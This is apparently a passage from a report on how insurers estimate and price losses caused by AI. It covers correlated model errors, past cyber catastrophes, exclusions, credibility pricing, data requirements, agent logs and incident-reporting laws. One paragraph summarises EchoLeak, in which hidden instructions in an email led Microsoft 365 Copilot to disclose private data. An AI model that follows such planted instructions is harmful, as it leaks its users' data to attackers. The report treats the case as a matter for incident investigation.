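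More recent models also make many of the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and the models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. By the effective sample size formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Adding three Google Gemini models raises this to only 1.9.

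Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the same formula, which the paper credits to Kish (1965). Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, and their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent models.

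AI models appear to share more of their mistakes than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

Shared errors limit what a firm can gain by having several models check each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

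Similar judgements can also harm the same person repeatedly. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had ranked applicants at random. However, much of this difference may be legitimate, since competent recruiters would also agree about the weakest candidates. Hedden and Raghavan (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026) doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of excluding people from a whole market.

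A more technical objection is that models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data, allowing for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess correlation shrank, and some became slightly negative. But the analysis has to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so it cannot distinguish a blind spot that all the models share from a hard question. When the researchers analysed OpenAI's models alone, the correlation between them almost disappeared, but it became visible again when they added models from other companies. They conclude that the result depends on which models an analyst compares and what counts as independence.

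Other tests suggest that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, which they measured using weaker models, the correlation between the leading models' errors hardly changed on their main test. Kohli estimated that difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the nine models' accuracy on the main dataset and what independent voters would have achieved.

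Why the models fail together matters little for an estimate of total harm. If a hard tax question leads every model to the same wrong answer, firms with different suppliers will all make the same error.

Even so, the correlations from these tests can't go into the formula as the correlation between firms' losses. Every model in a test answers the same questions, but firms give their models different work. One firm may never give its model the tax question, and another firm's accountant may catch the error. The tests show that switching suppliers removes less risk than it seems to, but they don't show how many firms would lose money in the same year.

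### What past cyber catastrophes cost

Cyber events give some evidence of how large shared losses can be. Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* lists twelve events between 1999 and 2017 that each caused at least $500 million in economic losses, including two that it puts at more than $35 billion. Only WannaCry and NotPetya, two malware attacks in 2017, caused meaningful losses for insurers worldwide.

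| Event | Total loss | Insured loss |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $50 million to $60 million |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Above $3 billion |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone | $300 million to $1.5 billion, early estimates |
| AWS outage, 2025 | No estimate available | $38 million to $581 million, early estimate |

NotPetya caused two and a half times the total loss of WannaCry but at least 50 times the insured loss. Verisk suggests the difference arose because NotPetya hit larger companies, whose property insurance covered business interruption. Two companies' claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss, which would have been roughly $600 million without them. The size of individual losses therefore mattered at least as much as the number of victims.

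About 85% of NotPetya's insured loss came from property policies that didn't explicitly cover cyber events, so a complete set of cyber insurance claims would have left out most of it. The losses also took years to emerge. FedEx first put its cost at $300 million, but Verisk later found an economic impact of about $1 billion, and a shareholder lawsuit followed two years after the attack. AI losses could be just as scattered across types of policy, because insurers are still deciding which policies cover them.

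The CrowdStrike failure had a very different result. Fortune (2024) reports an estimate of $5.4 billion in damage to Fortune 500 companies. However, the insurance broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of only $300 million to $1 billion, and CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) estimated that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Many policies also cover business interruption only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, so firms had time to recover before they could claim. A year later, people in the industry told Insurance Insider US that the financial impact on insurers had been negligible.

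### Using scenarios when history runs out

Insurers can't wait 298 years for data, so they use accumulation models, which estimate losses from hypothetical events. An analyst chooses a scenario, such as a three-day outage at a cloud provider, and identifies the policyholders that depend on that provider. The model then estimates how many would have a loss and how much each policy would pay. The analyst also gives the scenario a yearly probability. Repeating this for many scenarios produces an expected yearly loss and an estimate of how large losses could be in a rare, bad year.

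Guy Carpenter and CyberCube's *Looking Beyond the Clouds* (2019) applied this approach to cyber insurance in the United States. The most expensive scenario was widespread data loss caused by a leading provider of operating systems, with insured losses of up to $23.8 billion. The most likely was data theft from a large email provider. Five types of scenario accounted for about three quarters of the average yearly loss, so the result depended heavily on the inputs for those five.

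Some inputs to such a model are facts, and others are closer to guesses:

| Input | Usual basis | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Limits and waiting periods | Policy documents | Known, although courts may dispute the wording |
| Which firms use the supplier | Internet scans and questionnaires | Partly known |
| What they use it for | Questionnaires | Incomplete and soon out of date |
| Share of users harmed, and for how long | A few past events and expert judgement | Largely assumed |
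| Yearly probability | Expert judgement if nothing similar has happened | Assumed |

It is particularly hard to find out what firms use an AI supplier for. Laux and colleagues explain that an outside scan can reveal that a company uses Claude, but can't easily show what for. A firm whose staff polish emails with Claude could produce the same scan result as a firm that lets it make payments. Weber and colleagues say that most published models of how cyber losses spread between firms are still "toy models".

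The estimate can depend mostly on the assumed inputs. In the 10,000-policy portfolio, suppose one expert thinks the shared event has a 1% yearly probability and would cause full-limit losses at 2% of policyholders, while another puts these figures at 5% and 10%. The first expert's expected yearly cost is 0.01 × 200 × $2 million = $4 million. The second's is 0.05 × 1,000 × $2 million = $100 million. Nobody can tell from the portfolio's claims history which expert is closer.

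Modeled losses remain very uncertain even after an event. CyberCube's estimate of insured losses from the AWS outage ranged from $38 million to $581 million, a factor of 15, although the outage's cause and duration were already public. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) put the likely figure at about $40 million, near the bottom of that range.

The stated probabilities also need care. CyberCube said that the industry should expect a loss like the CrowdStrike failure once every two to six years, but also that the failure could be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of policies that explicitly cover cyber events. At that rate, at least three such losses would be expected in 20 years. Part of the explanation is that the market used to be much smaller, so the same failure would have cost insurers less. The estimated rate therefore comes from a model of today's market rather than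 a count of past losses.

Scenarios are still useful for finding out which supplier's failure would do the most harm and whether an insurer could survive it. These results depend much less on the yearly probability of a failure than the expected loss does.

### Reasons to expect smaller losses

The number of firms that use a model is a poor estimate of how many would suffer a loss if it failed. Firms may run different versions, connect them to different data and give them different permissions. An invented fact could ruin a legal filing but do no harm in a first draft that an editor checks. CrowdStrike's customers included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, yet the outage affected fewer than 1% of insured companies worldwide, most of which are far smaller than Fortune 500 firms. Gen Re's $8 billion figure is an upper limit for its scenario, not a forecast.

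Contracts can also cap what an insurer pays. If each policy in the example paid at most $100,000 for losses from a shared event, the insurer's $1 billion loss would fall to $50 million, although the policyholders would bear the other $950 million.

The insurance market is also large enough to absorb events like those of recent years. Insurers collected nearly $15 billion in cyber premiums in 2025, according to S&P Global, about ten times the highest CrowdStrike estimate above.

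The modest cost of recent events partly reflects luck. CyberCube notes that CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after about 90 minutes, and that 90% of systems were working again 19 hours later. An attacker who had put the same code on the same computers would not have withdrawn it. According to the insurance news site Artemis, the CrowdStrike failure was only the third event that PCS, Verisk's catastrophe data service, had classed as a cyber catastrophe. Three events are too few to tell whether the next large AI failure is more likely to resemble CrowdStrike, which had little effect on insurers' accounts, or NotPetya, which cost them more than $3 billion.

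## What insurers and analysts do when loss data are thin

Businesses renew their insurance every year, so insurers have to decide how to treat AI losses long before the records can support a reliable estimate. They have six main options, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Option | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Exclude AI losses | Insurers and courts can tell which losses AI caused |
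| Cap the payment | Few policies reach the cap in the same year |
| Borrow figures from similar losses | AI losses are about as frequent, or as large, as the losses in the borrowed figures |
| Price from tests of the system | Errors in a test predict losses in use |
| Ask experts | The experts know more than past claims can show |
| Infer losses from other insurers' prices | Those insurers knew what losses to expect |

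### What claims show so far

The insurance broker Willis found in *Cyber Claims in Focus 2026* (2026) that AI was amplifying existing threats such as ransomware and social engineering (tricking employees into handing over money or access), but was not yet driving cyber insurance claims on its own. Willis used about 5,500 claims from more than 95 countries, for which insurers had paid around $1 billion. The claims run from 2013 to January 2026, so nearly ten of the thirteen years came before ChatGPT.

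Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) breaks down the insurer's claims by region and company size but gives no separate figure for AI. Chubb treats AI-related losses as ordinary cyber incidents, such as an employee mistakenly uploading personal data to a public chatbot. Lawsuits provide little more information about the businesses that insurers mostly cover. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports that a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits found that companies deploying AI rarely appear so far.

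AI claims may be rare because AI causes few losses, or because claims data miss some of the losses. Claims handlers may record a deepfake fraud as social engineering. Some policies exclude AI losses, so the business pays and never files a claim. Other claims haven't arrived yet, because a liability claim usually begins when someone sues, which can be years after the harm.

Suppose AI plays an essential part in 400 losses among an insurer's customers. Half of them fall under policies that exclude AI. Of the other 200, half have not yet led to a claim, and claims handlers label one in ten of the remaining 100 as AI-related, so the insurer counts ten AI claims. It would count the same number if AI had played an essential part in only ten losses and all ten had led to correctly labelled claims.

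Willis's own finding suggests that labelling is at least part of the explanation. If AI is making ransomware and social engineering worse, some of its cost is already in the totals for those categories. An insurer could check by rereading a sample of these claims for evidence that AI was used.

### Excluding AI losses or capping them

Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley filed a broader "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that cover company directors and professional errors. In July, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described rising interest in such wording. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't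 covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026).

An insurer that excludes AI losses doesn't have to estimate them but must still identify them. If an employee pays a criminal after a video call with an AI-generated imitation of the finance director, the loss is both an ordinary fraud loss and an AI loss. Whether the insurer pays then depends on the wording of the exclusion, which the parties may interpret differently.

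Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policy wording doesn't mention AI, which could lead to disputed claims. Insurers call any unplanned cover that results "silent". They had the same problem with cyber losses such as those from NotPetya, and the Lloyd's of London insurance market responded by requiring explicit wording on cyber risk.

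*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed map of current cover. It compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, for a total of 1,430 combinations. Insurers had a visible position on 461 of these, of which 52.7% were explicit cover, 27.5% were silence and 19.7% were exclusion.

These percentages don't mean that insurance covers half of AI losses, because the researchers gave every product equal weight, however few customers it had. One specialist policy, from the start-up AIUC, accounts for 44 of the 243 combinations with explicit cover. Verisk's exclusion, which any US insurer using its forms can adopt, accounts for only three of the 91 exclusions, because the researchers counted only threats that its published wording directly captures. They relied mainly on public materials, including product pages, and call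 their figure for explicit cover an upper bound.

Businesses may not realise what coverage they have lost. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, more than 60% of medium and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI risks. Erin Kenneally, a specialist in cyber and AI insurance, says insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding coverage for it (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, so it would benefit if they wanted to cover more of it.

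Insurers that cover AI losses usually cap the payout. The specialist firm Armilla offers limits of up to $25 million, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. One failure shared by many policyholders could still lead to thousands of capped claims.

### Borrowing figures from similar losses

Cyber claims are an obvious source of a starting estimate. Between 2020 and 2025, Chubb's US policyholders with revenue below $100 million made between 1.08 and 2.55 cyber claims a year per 100 policies. An insurer might therefore start by assuming two AI claims a year per 100 policies.

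The choice of comparison group makes a large difference. Chubb's larger US policyholders made more than five claims per 100 policies in each of those years. Its small policyholders in Australia and New Zealand made between 0.28 and 0.58, although Chubb used a lower revenue limit to define "small" there. The figures don't show which of these groups, if any, AI losses will resemble.

Borrowed figures are more defensible for severity than for frequency. Restoring a deleted customer database probably costs about the same whether an employee or an AI agent deleted it. But how often agents delete databases depends on how many companies use agents, what access the agents have and how reliable they are. Records of past human errors are little help in estimating any of these.

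In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) keep these two uses separate. They propose pricing insurance for AI agents from traces, which are logs of an agent's actions. Their method scores each action by features such as whether it can be reversed and how much it affects. For example, reading a file adds nothing to the score, while permanently deleting one adds a lot. The method then combines the trace with the customer's assets and the policy's terms to estimate an expected claim.

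No large set of insurance claims for AI agents exists, so the researchers checked their assumptions against two collections of outside records:

- **Severity:** They collected 31 public events with known sums, from the small chatbot award against Air Canada to the $2.3 billion cost of a cyberattack on the payments company Change Healthcare. These show whether the assumed losses are of a plausible size.
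- **Types of loss:** They sorted 10,037 incidents from a public cybersecurity database into their own loss categories, such as fraud and disrupted operations. All but one incident fitted at least one category.

Neither collection can be used to estimate a frequency. The 31 events were hand-picked and include some of the best-known corporate disasters, and many didn't involve AI. The cyber incidents show what can go wrong with computer systems, but not how often agents cause it. The second result is also a fairly weak check on the categories, because they are so broad that almost any incident would fit.

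The frequencies in the simulation are assumptions based on how often AI systems fail benchmark tests. For financial tasks, the researchers assume a 15% chance of failure and a mean loss of $501,000, which implies an expected loss of about $75,000 per task. No company would use an agent that cost it this much. The researchers present their results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as usable insurance rates.

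In that comparison, the average pricing error in the simulated portfolio fell from $17,700 with one price for everyone to $569 with trace-based prices. But the "true" losses were also simulated, so the result shows that the method can recover losses the researchers generated themselves. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels on real coding traces without changes. This supports the labelling rules but, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

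### Pricing from tests

Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has sold aiSure, a policy priced from tests of the AI system. Munich Re's experts examine the system, and its measured error rate helps determine the price. In one version, an AI company guarantees its customers that a model will perform to a stated standard, and Munich Re covers the cost if it doesn't. Some versions pay for a business's own losses after an AI failure, without anyone having to sue.

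Insurance for a performance guarantee is easier to price than general liability because the policy defines a measurable failure and fixes the payment in advance. The insurer can therefore estimate its expected payment without any past claims. Suppose a company guarantees that its software will misread no more than 6% of invoices, and the insurer will pay $1 million if the software misses that standard. In a test of 1,000 invoices, the software misreads 40, or 4%, with a 95% interval of about 2.9% to 5.4%, so a breach looks unlikely. If the insurer puts the probability of a breach at 2%, the expected payment is $20,000.

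The estimate still depends on the test invoices resembling the ones customers will submit. A new supplier's layout or an update to the model could push the error rate above 6%. The error rate also doesn't measure how much each error costs. A misread digit takes a minute to correct if the customer's staff check every payment, but the same error could cost $400,000 if the customer lets the software pay invoices automatically.

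This gap is wider for AI agents and general-purpose chatbots. Joerg Proeve's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, published by Insurance Thought Leadership, points out that a test of a public chatbot does not show what an agent is authorized to do or which approvals it needs. The article also quotes the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded in June 2026 that current evaluation methods "were not designed for underwriting". To price liability from a test, an insurer would need to show that the score predicts how often losses happen and how large they are. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of this.

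Even detailed records of real behaviour predict failure only moderately well. Xu and colleagues applied their risk score to 5,000 coding traces. Given one failed and one successful task, the score would rank the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A failed coding task is also very different from an insured loss, since most failures waste little more than the time needed to try again.

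Among other insurers, AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before insuring it, and Testudo relies on data from AI lawsuits. Most technology companies buy ordinary professional liability cover with an AI clause added. According to Proeve, insurers price this cover using revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without assessing the AI system.

### Combining expert judgement with a few claims

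Experts can assess risks that have not yet led to claims. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) uses expert judgement to compare seven types of insurance policy with 15 AI risks, which Kenneally considered the only practical method. Kenneally judged both insurance and security controls to be weakest for discrimination, harmful outputs and autonomous actions. Such ratings can help a business find gaps in its cover, but they don't provide a probability of loss. Kenneally also considers current incident databases too weak to support traditional actuarial models.

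Once a few claims arrive, actuaries can combine them with an initial judgement by using credibility theory. The initial judgement, or prior, works like a set of imaginary past claims:

estimated frequency = (prior claims + observed claims) / (prior policy-years + observed policy-years)

This formula follows if claims are independent and the prior takes a standard mathematical form called a gamma distribution.

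Suppose an insurer starts with the rate suggested by Chubb's figures, two claims per 100 policy-years, and then observes three claims in 500 policy-years. Its estimate is

(2 + 3) / (100 + 500) = 0.83% a year.

The observed rate alone is 0.6%. The new estimate gives it five sixths of the weight, because 500 of the 600 policy-years are real.

Another actuary might agree that 2% is the best initial guess but be more or less confident in it. In the table, a weak prior has the same weight as ten policy-years of data, and a strong one the same weight as 1,000. The last column assumes a mean claim of $250,000.

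| Prior | Weight on observed claims | Estimated frequency | 95% range | Expected claims cost per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: 0.2 claims in 10 policy-years | 98% | 0.63% | 0.14% to 1.5% | $1,600 |
| Medium: 2 in 100 | 83% | 0.83% | 0.27% to 1.7% | $2,100 |
| Strong: 20 in 1,000 | 33% | 1.53% | 0.97% to 2.2% | $3,800 |

The actuary with the strong prior would charge more than twice as much as the one with the weak prior, although both started from the same rate and saw the same claims. With ten times as much data (30 claims in 5,000 policy-years), their estimates would be 0.83% and 0.60% respectively, so judgement would still matter, but much less.

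The claims offer some evidence against the strong prior. If the true frequency were 2%, we would expect ten claims in 500 policy-years, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1%. But this assumes that all claims have been reported. If three more have yet to be reported, the estimate under the medium prior rises from 0.83% to 8 / 600, or 1.33%. Those late claims would change the estimate more than switching from the weak prior to the medium one.

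Credibility theory also assumes that the future will look like a weighted average of the past, as an essay from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) points out. That assumption is questionable for AI. If the policyholders have switched to a new model that can make payments by itself, 500 policy-years with the old model deserve much less weight than the formula gives them.

### Inferring losses from insurance prices

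If insurers set prices according to the losses they expect, an analyst can infer those expected losses from the prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) did this for cyber insurance in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, using pricing documents that 26 insurers filed with the Californian regulator between 2008 and 2018. They calculated 6,828 prices for a hypothetical retailer with annual revenue of $50 million, each for a different combination of insurer, policy limit and deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays).

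How much the price rises with the limit indicates how likely the insurer thinks large losses are. In one set of rates, cover of $1 million with a $25,000 deductible costs $4,964, and raising the limit to $2 million adds $655. If the price equals the expected payment, the insurer expects to pay $655 a year on the second million. Dividing that by $1 million gives an average chance of about one in 1,500 that a loss reaches any given point in that range. The third million adds $561, which implies a chance of about one in 1,800.

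Woods and colleagues automated this reasoning. For each insurer, they used a computer to adjust several standard loss distributions until the prices each implied were closer to the real ones. The gamma distribution fitted best for 16 of the 26 insurers, and its prices were wrong by 22% on average. The researchers then averaged the best-fitting distributions across all the insurers. They named the result after a county fair where visitors guessed the weight of an ox, because averaging many guesses can cancel out individual errors.

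The combined distribution gives the retailer a 2.3% chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million. The expected loss is $428,000 a year, which is strange because the insurers' mean base premium for liability cover was only $7,211.

Most of the difference comes from losses that the policies would never have paid. Prices, like records of capped claims, contain no information about how far losses go beyond a policy's limit, but the fitted curve continues past it. One insurer's curve accounts for 99.2% of the probability of losses above $100 million, although that insurer offered no more than $5 million of cover. Including that curve more than doubles the expected loss. Over half of the $428,000 comes from losses between $1 billion and $10 billion, which are at least 20 times the retailer's annual revenue.

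Capping each loss at $1 million gives a more useful figure. The published probabilities then imply an expected loss of roughly $14,000 a year, ignoring losses below $10,000. Insurance prices can therefore support an estimate of capped losses, but not of total losses.

The method also reproduces any mistakes the insurers made. Averaging helps if some insurers overestimate losses and others underestimate them, but not if they share a wrong belief. Ransomware may be an example of a shared mistake. The insurers charged an average of $843 to add ransomware cover, about 12% of the price of liability cover, so the method gives ransomware a small expected loss. Kenneally argues that insurers underpriced this risk before 2021, and Willis now finds that ransomware has the highest severity of any type of cyber loss. Narrow cover or a real change in the threat may explain part of the difference, but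 prices from 2018 gave little indication of the later severity.

Prices also change for reasons unrelated to losses. An insurer may charge less to win customers or to collect claims data on an unfamiliar risk, which would make the method's estimate of losses too low. One insurer in the study cut its price by more than 40% after nine years, and the method would treat this as an equal fall in expected losses. In 2026, cyber insurers were offering more cover for less money, according to S&P Global. Woods and colleagues also assume that the price equals the expected payment, which pushes the estimate up because it counts the insurer's costs and profit as losses.

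Analysts could apply the method to AI policies once enough insurers publish detailed prices. But if insurers set those prices from revenue and number of employees, analysts would learn little about AI from the results.

### Whether AI risk is insurable yet

Jia and colleagues assess generative AI against nine criteria for insurability that the insurance scholar Baruch Berliner published in 1982. The actuarial criteria include whether losses happen at random, whether insurers can estimate their frequency and average size, and whether an insurer could survive the largest possible loss. Others concern the law, public policy and whether customers can afford the premiums. The researchers find the most serious problems among the actuarial criteria. Uses of AI vary so much that insurers struggle to form a large group of similar risks, and one faulty model could harm many customers.

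Insurers also know less than their customers about how those customers use AI. In the survey by Jia and colleagues, firms that had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in buying insurance. If these firms are more likely to have another failure, an insurer that charges everyone the average price will attract the riskiest customers and lose money.

Leung and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a shortened version of the same criteria. They judge that hallucination (a model's invention of false information) and the gradual decline of a model's accuracy meet all six criteria. The conclusions differ partly because Leung and colleagues assess each threat separately, while Jia and colleagues assess generative AI as a whole. Leung and colleagues also cite the prices quoted by several insurers as evidence that pricing is feasible, but these quotes show only that insurers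 are willing to sell the cover, not that they can estimate the losses.

The two groups largely agree about the risk that a model used by many businesses will fail. Leung and colleagues find that this risk does not meet three of their criteria, because the losses would not be independent, would have no clear upper limit and would be too expensive to insure. They found no public product that covers the combined losses across many insurers' customers.

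The usual reply to the lack of data is that insurers have always covered new risks before they had good data. Woods and colleagues mention insurance for voyages into uncharted territory, in an industry that dates back to at least 14th-century Italy. Jia and colleagues add electricity, the internet and mobile phones, and urge insurers to begin with scenarios and pilot products instead of waiting for "perfect data". An insurer can start with low limits and a high price, then adjust both each year as claims arrive. Some parts of an AI loss are also familiar, since courts already assign liability and insurers already know how to calculate a business's lost income.

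This is a good argument for selling limited cover, but early prices can still be badly wrong. Cyber insurers relied for years on customers' own descriptions of their security, and Proeve recalls that many customers who claimed to require a second login step had not set it up properly. Insurers started checking only when the ransomware wave of 2020 and 2021 forced them to. They could then raise prices and tighten their terms, but a government that had used the earlier premiums to estimate the cost of ransomware would have had the wrong figure.

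## What better data collection would require

Insurers can sell limited cover on weak evidence, but reliably estimating how often AI causes harm, or how much that harm costs, requires better records. The two estimates require very different numbers of records.

### How much data an estimate needs

Suppose an analyst wants to know the frequency of some kind of AI incident to within 25%, at 95% confidence. If incidents happen independently, a count of k events has a standard error of about √k, which is 1/√k as a share of the count. The analyst therefore needs

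1.96 / √k = 0.25, so k = (1.96 / 0.25)² ≈ 61 events.

If 2% of firms have an incident each year, it takes about 3,100 firm-years to observe that many.

A mean loss needs far more data because losses differ so much in size. The number of losses required is

n = (1.96 × c / 0.25)²

where c is the standard deviation of the losses divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is ten times the mean, n is about 6,100. Advisen's cyber collection, with 13 years of events, had only 4,667 losses of known size.

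This formula fails when the variance is infinite, which happens in a Pareto tail with an index of 2 or less. The French police complaints gave indices between 1.02 and 1.24. With a tail that heavy, no fixed number of losses guarantees a given precision. Capping each loss makes the variance finite. For a Pareto distribution with a minimum loss of $10,000, an index of 1.1 and a cap of $2 million, c is about 3.

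| Quantity to estimate within 25% | Events needed | Firm-years at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 61 | 3,100 |
| Mean loss, capped at $2 million | 550 | 28,000 |
| Mean loss, standard deviation ten times the mean | 6,100 | 310,000 |
| Mean loss, infinite variance | No fixed number | No fixed number |

All of these figures assume that events are independent. If the correlation between firms' incidents is 0.01, a year of data from any number of firms is at most as informative as a year of data from 100 independent firms. Estimating even the frequency would then take about 30 years.

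AI systems change too quickly for analysts to build up data from a few firms over many years. The insurance blueprint *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete at roughly four months. If data went out of date after three months, an analyst who needed 3,100 firm-years of data would have to observe 12,400 firms at once. An insurer with 10,000 policies would see only about 50 incidents in a quarter. This is the best argument for pooling data, because a pool can cover many firms at the same time.

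A larger sample doesn't correct for missing reports. If firms report only half of their incidents, 61 reports will produce a frequency estimate that looks precise but is half the true value.

### Which fields a record needs

Each field in the table below repairs an error that affects current AI data.

| Field | Error it repairs |
|---|---|
| Date of the event and date of the report | Recent periods look safer than they were because reports arrive late |
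| System and exact version | Records of an old model distort the estimate for a new one |
| Supplier of the underlying model | Nobody can tell which losses could strike together |
| Cause, including what the AI did | The analyst attributes too much or too little of the loss to AI |
| Loss by type | Sums with different definitions enter the same average |
| Insured and uninsured cost | Policy limits hide the size of the largest losses |
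| Exposure | Growth in use looks like growth in danger |
| Reports of zero incidents | Silence could mean either safety or failure to report |
| Shared event number | Several records of one event count several times |

To estimate an incident rate, analysts need firms to report when they have had no incidents. Suppose 1,000 firms join a data pool and 12 of them report an incident. If the other 988 send nothing, the analyst can't tell how many had no incident and how many ignored the request. If instead 588 of them report having no incidents and 400 don't reply, the frequency among firms that replied is 12 in 600, or 2%, and the analyst knows which 400 firms to contact.

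The blueprint's preliminary list of fields includes the foundation model and product version, the type of harm, estimated losses, root causes, forensic data such as tool logs, start and end dates, and an incident number. The list doesn't include exposure, although the blueprint separately recommends that insurers track how much their customers use frontier AI. The incident and usage databases would have to define systems and customers in the same way for anyone to calculate incident rates from them.

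Firms would also need to update the cost fields over time, because the full cost of a large event can take years to emerge, as it did with NotPetya. A form that firms complete only once, soon after the event, would systematically understate the large losses that affect the mean most.

### What logs must show about an AI agent

The cause of an incident is especially hard to establish when it involves an AI agent, because agents carry out many steps with little supervision. Suppose a customer database is deleted while both an employee and an agent have access to it. An investigator would need to know which account issued the command, what the user had asked the agent to do, what else the agent had read, and who had given it permission to delete data.

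Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the necessary evidence into three groups:

- **Activity logs** contain the instructions from the user and developer, outside material such as emails and web pages, the model's written reasoning, its outputs and actions, and the time of each step.
- **System documentation** identifies the exact version of the model and of the software around it. Change logs help an investigator check whether a recent update introduced the fault.
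- **Tool records** cover what each tool allowed the agent to do, how the agent got access, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after the agent used it.

They illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers found that an attacker could get Copilot to disclose private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but outsiders couldn't tell why the model had followed the instructions. An insurer could attribute a loss to Copilot without knowing why, since the logs would show that it disclosed the data. But the insurer would need to know why to judge whether Microsoft's fix had made another loss less likely.

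Logs are limited evidence of what caused an incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its action. Logs also can't show whether an employee would have made the same mistake. But an investigator with access to the same version of the model and the same inputs could rerun the task. If the agent deleted the database in 30 of 100 reruns, that would at least indicate how likely the error was under those conditions.

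The logs may no longer exist when someone needs them. In 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. In the pooled incident data from news reports, the median gap between the start of a harm and its listing was 117 days. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period for investigations, and storing logs longer for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend a user's money.

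Even this system would miss some failures because nobody would know to open an investigation. The blueprint warns that an agent can appear to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results. Software that looks for anomalies could catch some of these errors, but firms with better detection would then appear to have more incidents.

### What current laws collect

The EU and three US states have laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. The main provisions are as follows:

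| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies behind high-risk systems and the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| In effect | High-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028; general-purpose model duties since August 2025 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
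| Threshold | "Serious incident", such as a death or serious harm to health or property | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" | "Critical safety incident" |
| Usual deadline | Up to 15 days for high-risk systems, less for the gravest cases | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Publication | No duty to combine or publish reports | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from January 2029 |

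The state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All three laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

In July 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. The article on incident reports is not among the sections that Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes as postponed, but the rules that define a high-risk system are, so the reporting duty will probably have little effect before those dates.

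The EU law should eventually be the most useful of the four for ordinary harms, because it covers many kinds of system and its reporting duty isn't limited to catastrophes. Its reports will still be incomplete, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless someone substantially modifies them. A count of all high-risk systems would therefore be the wrong denominator for an incident rate. The reports will also go to different authorities. Orrick notes that the EU's AI Office will now receive them directly for some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This may reduce fragmentation, but Mengesha and colleagues found no duty to consolidate the rest.

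### Why catastrophe rules miss ordinary losses

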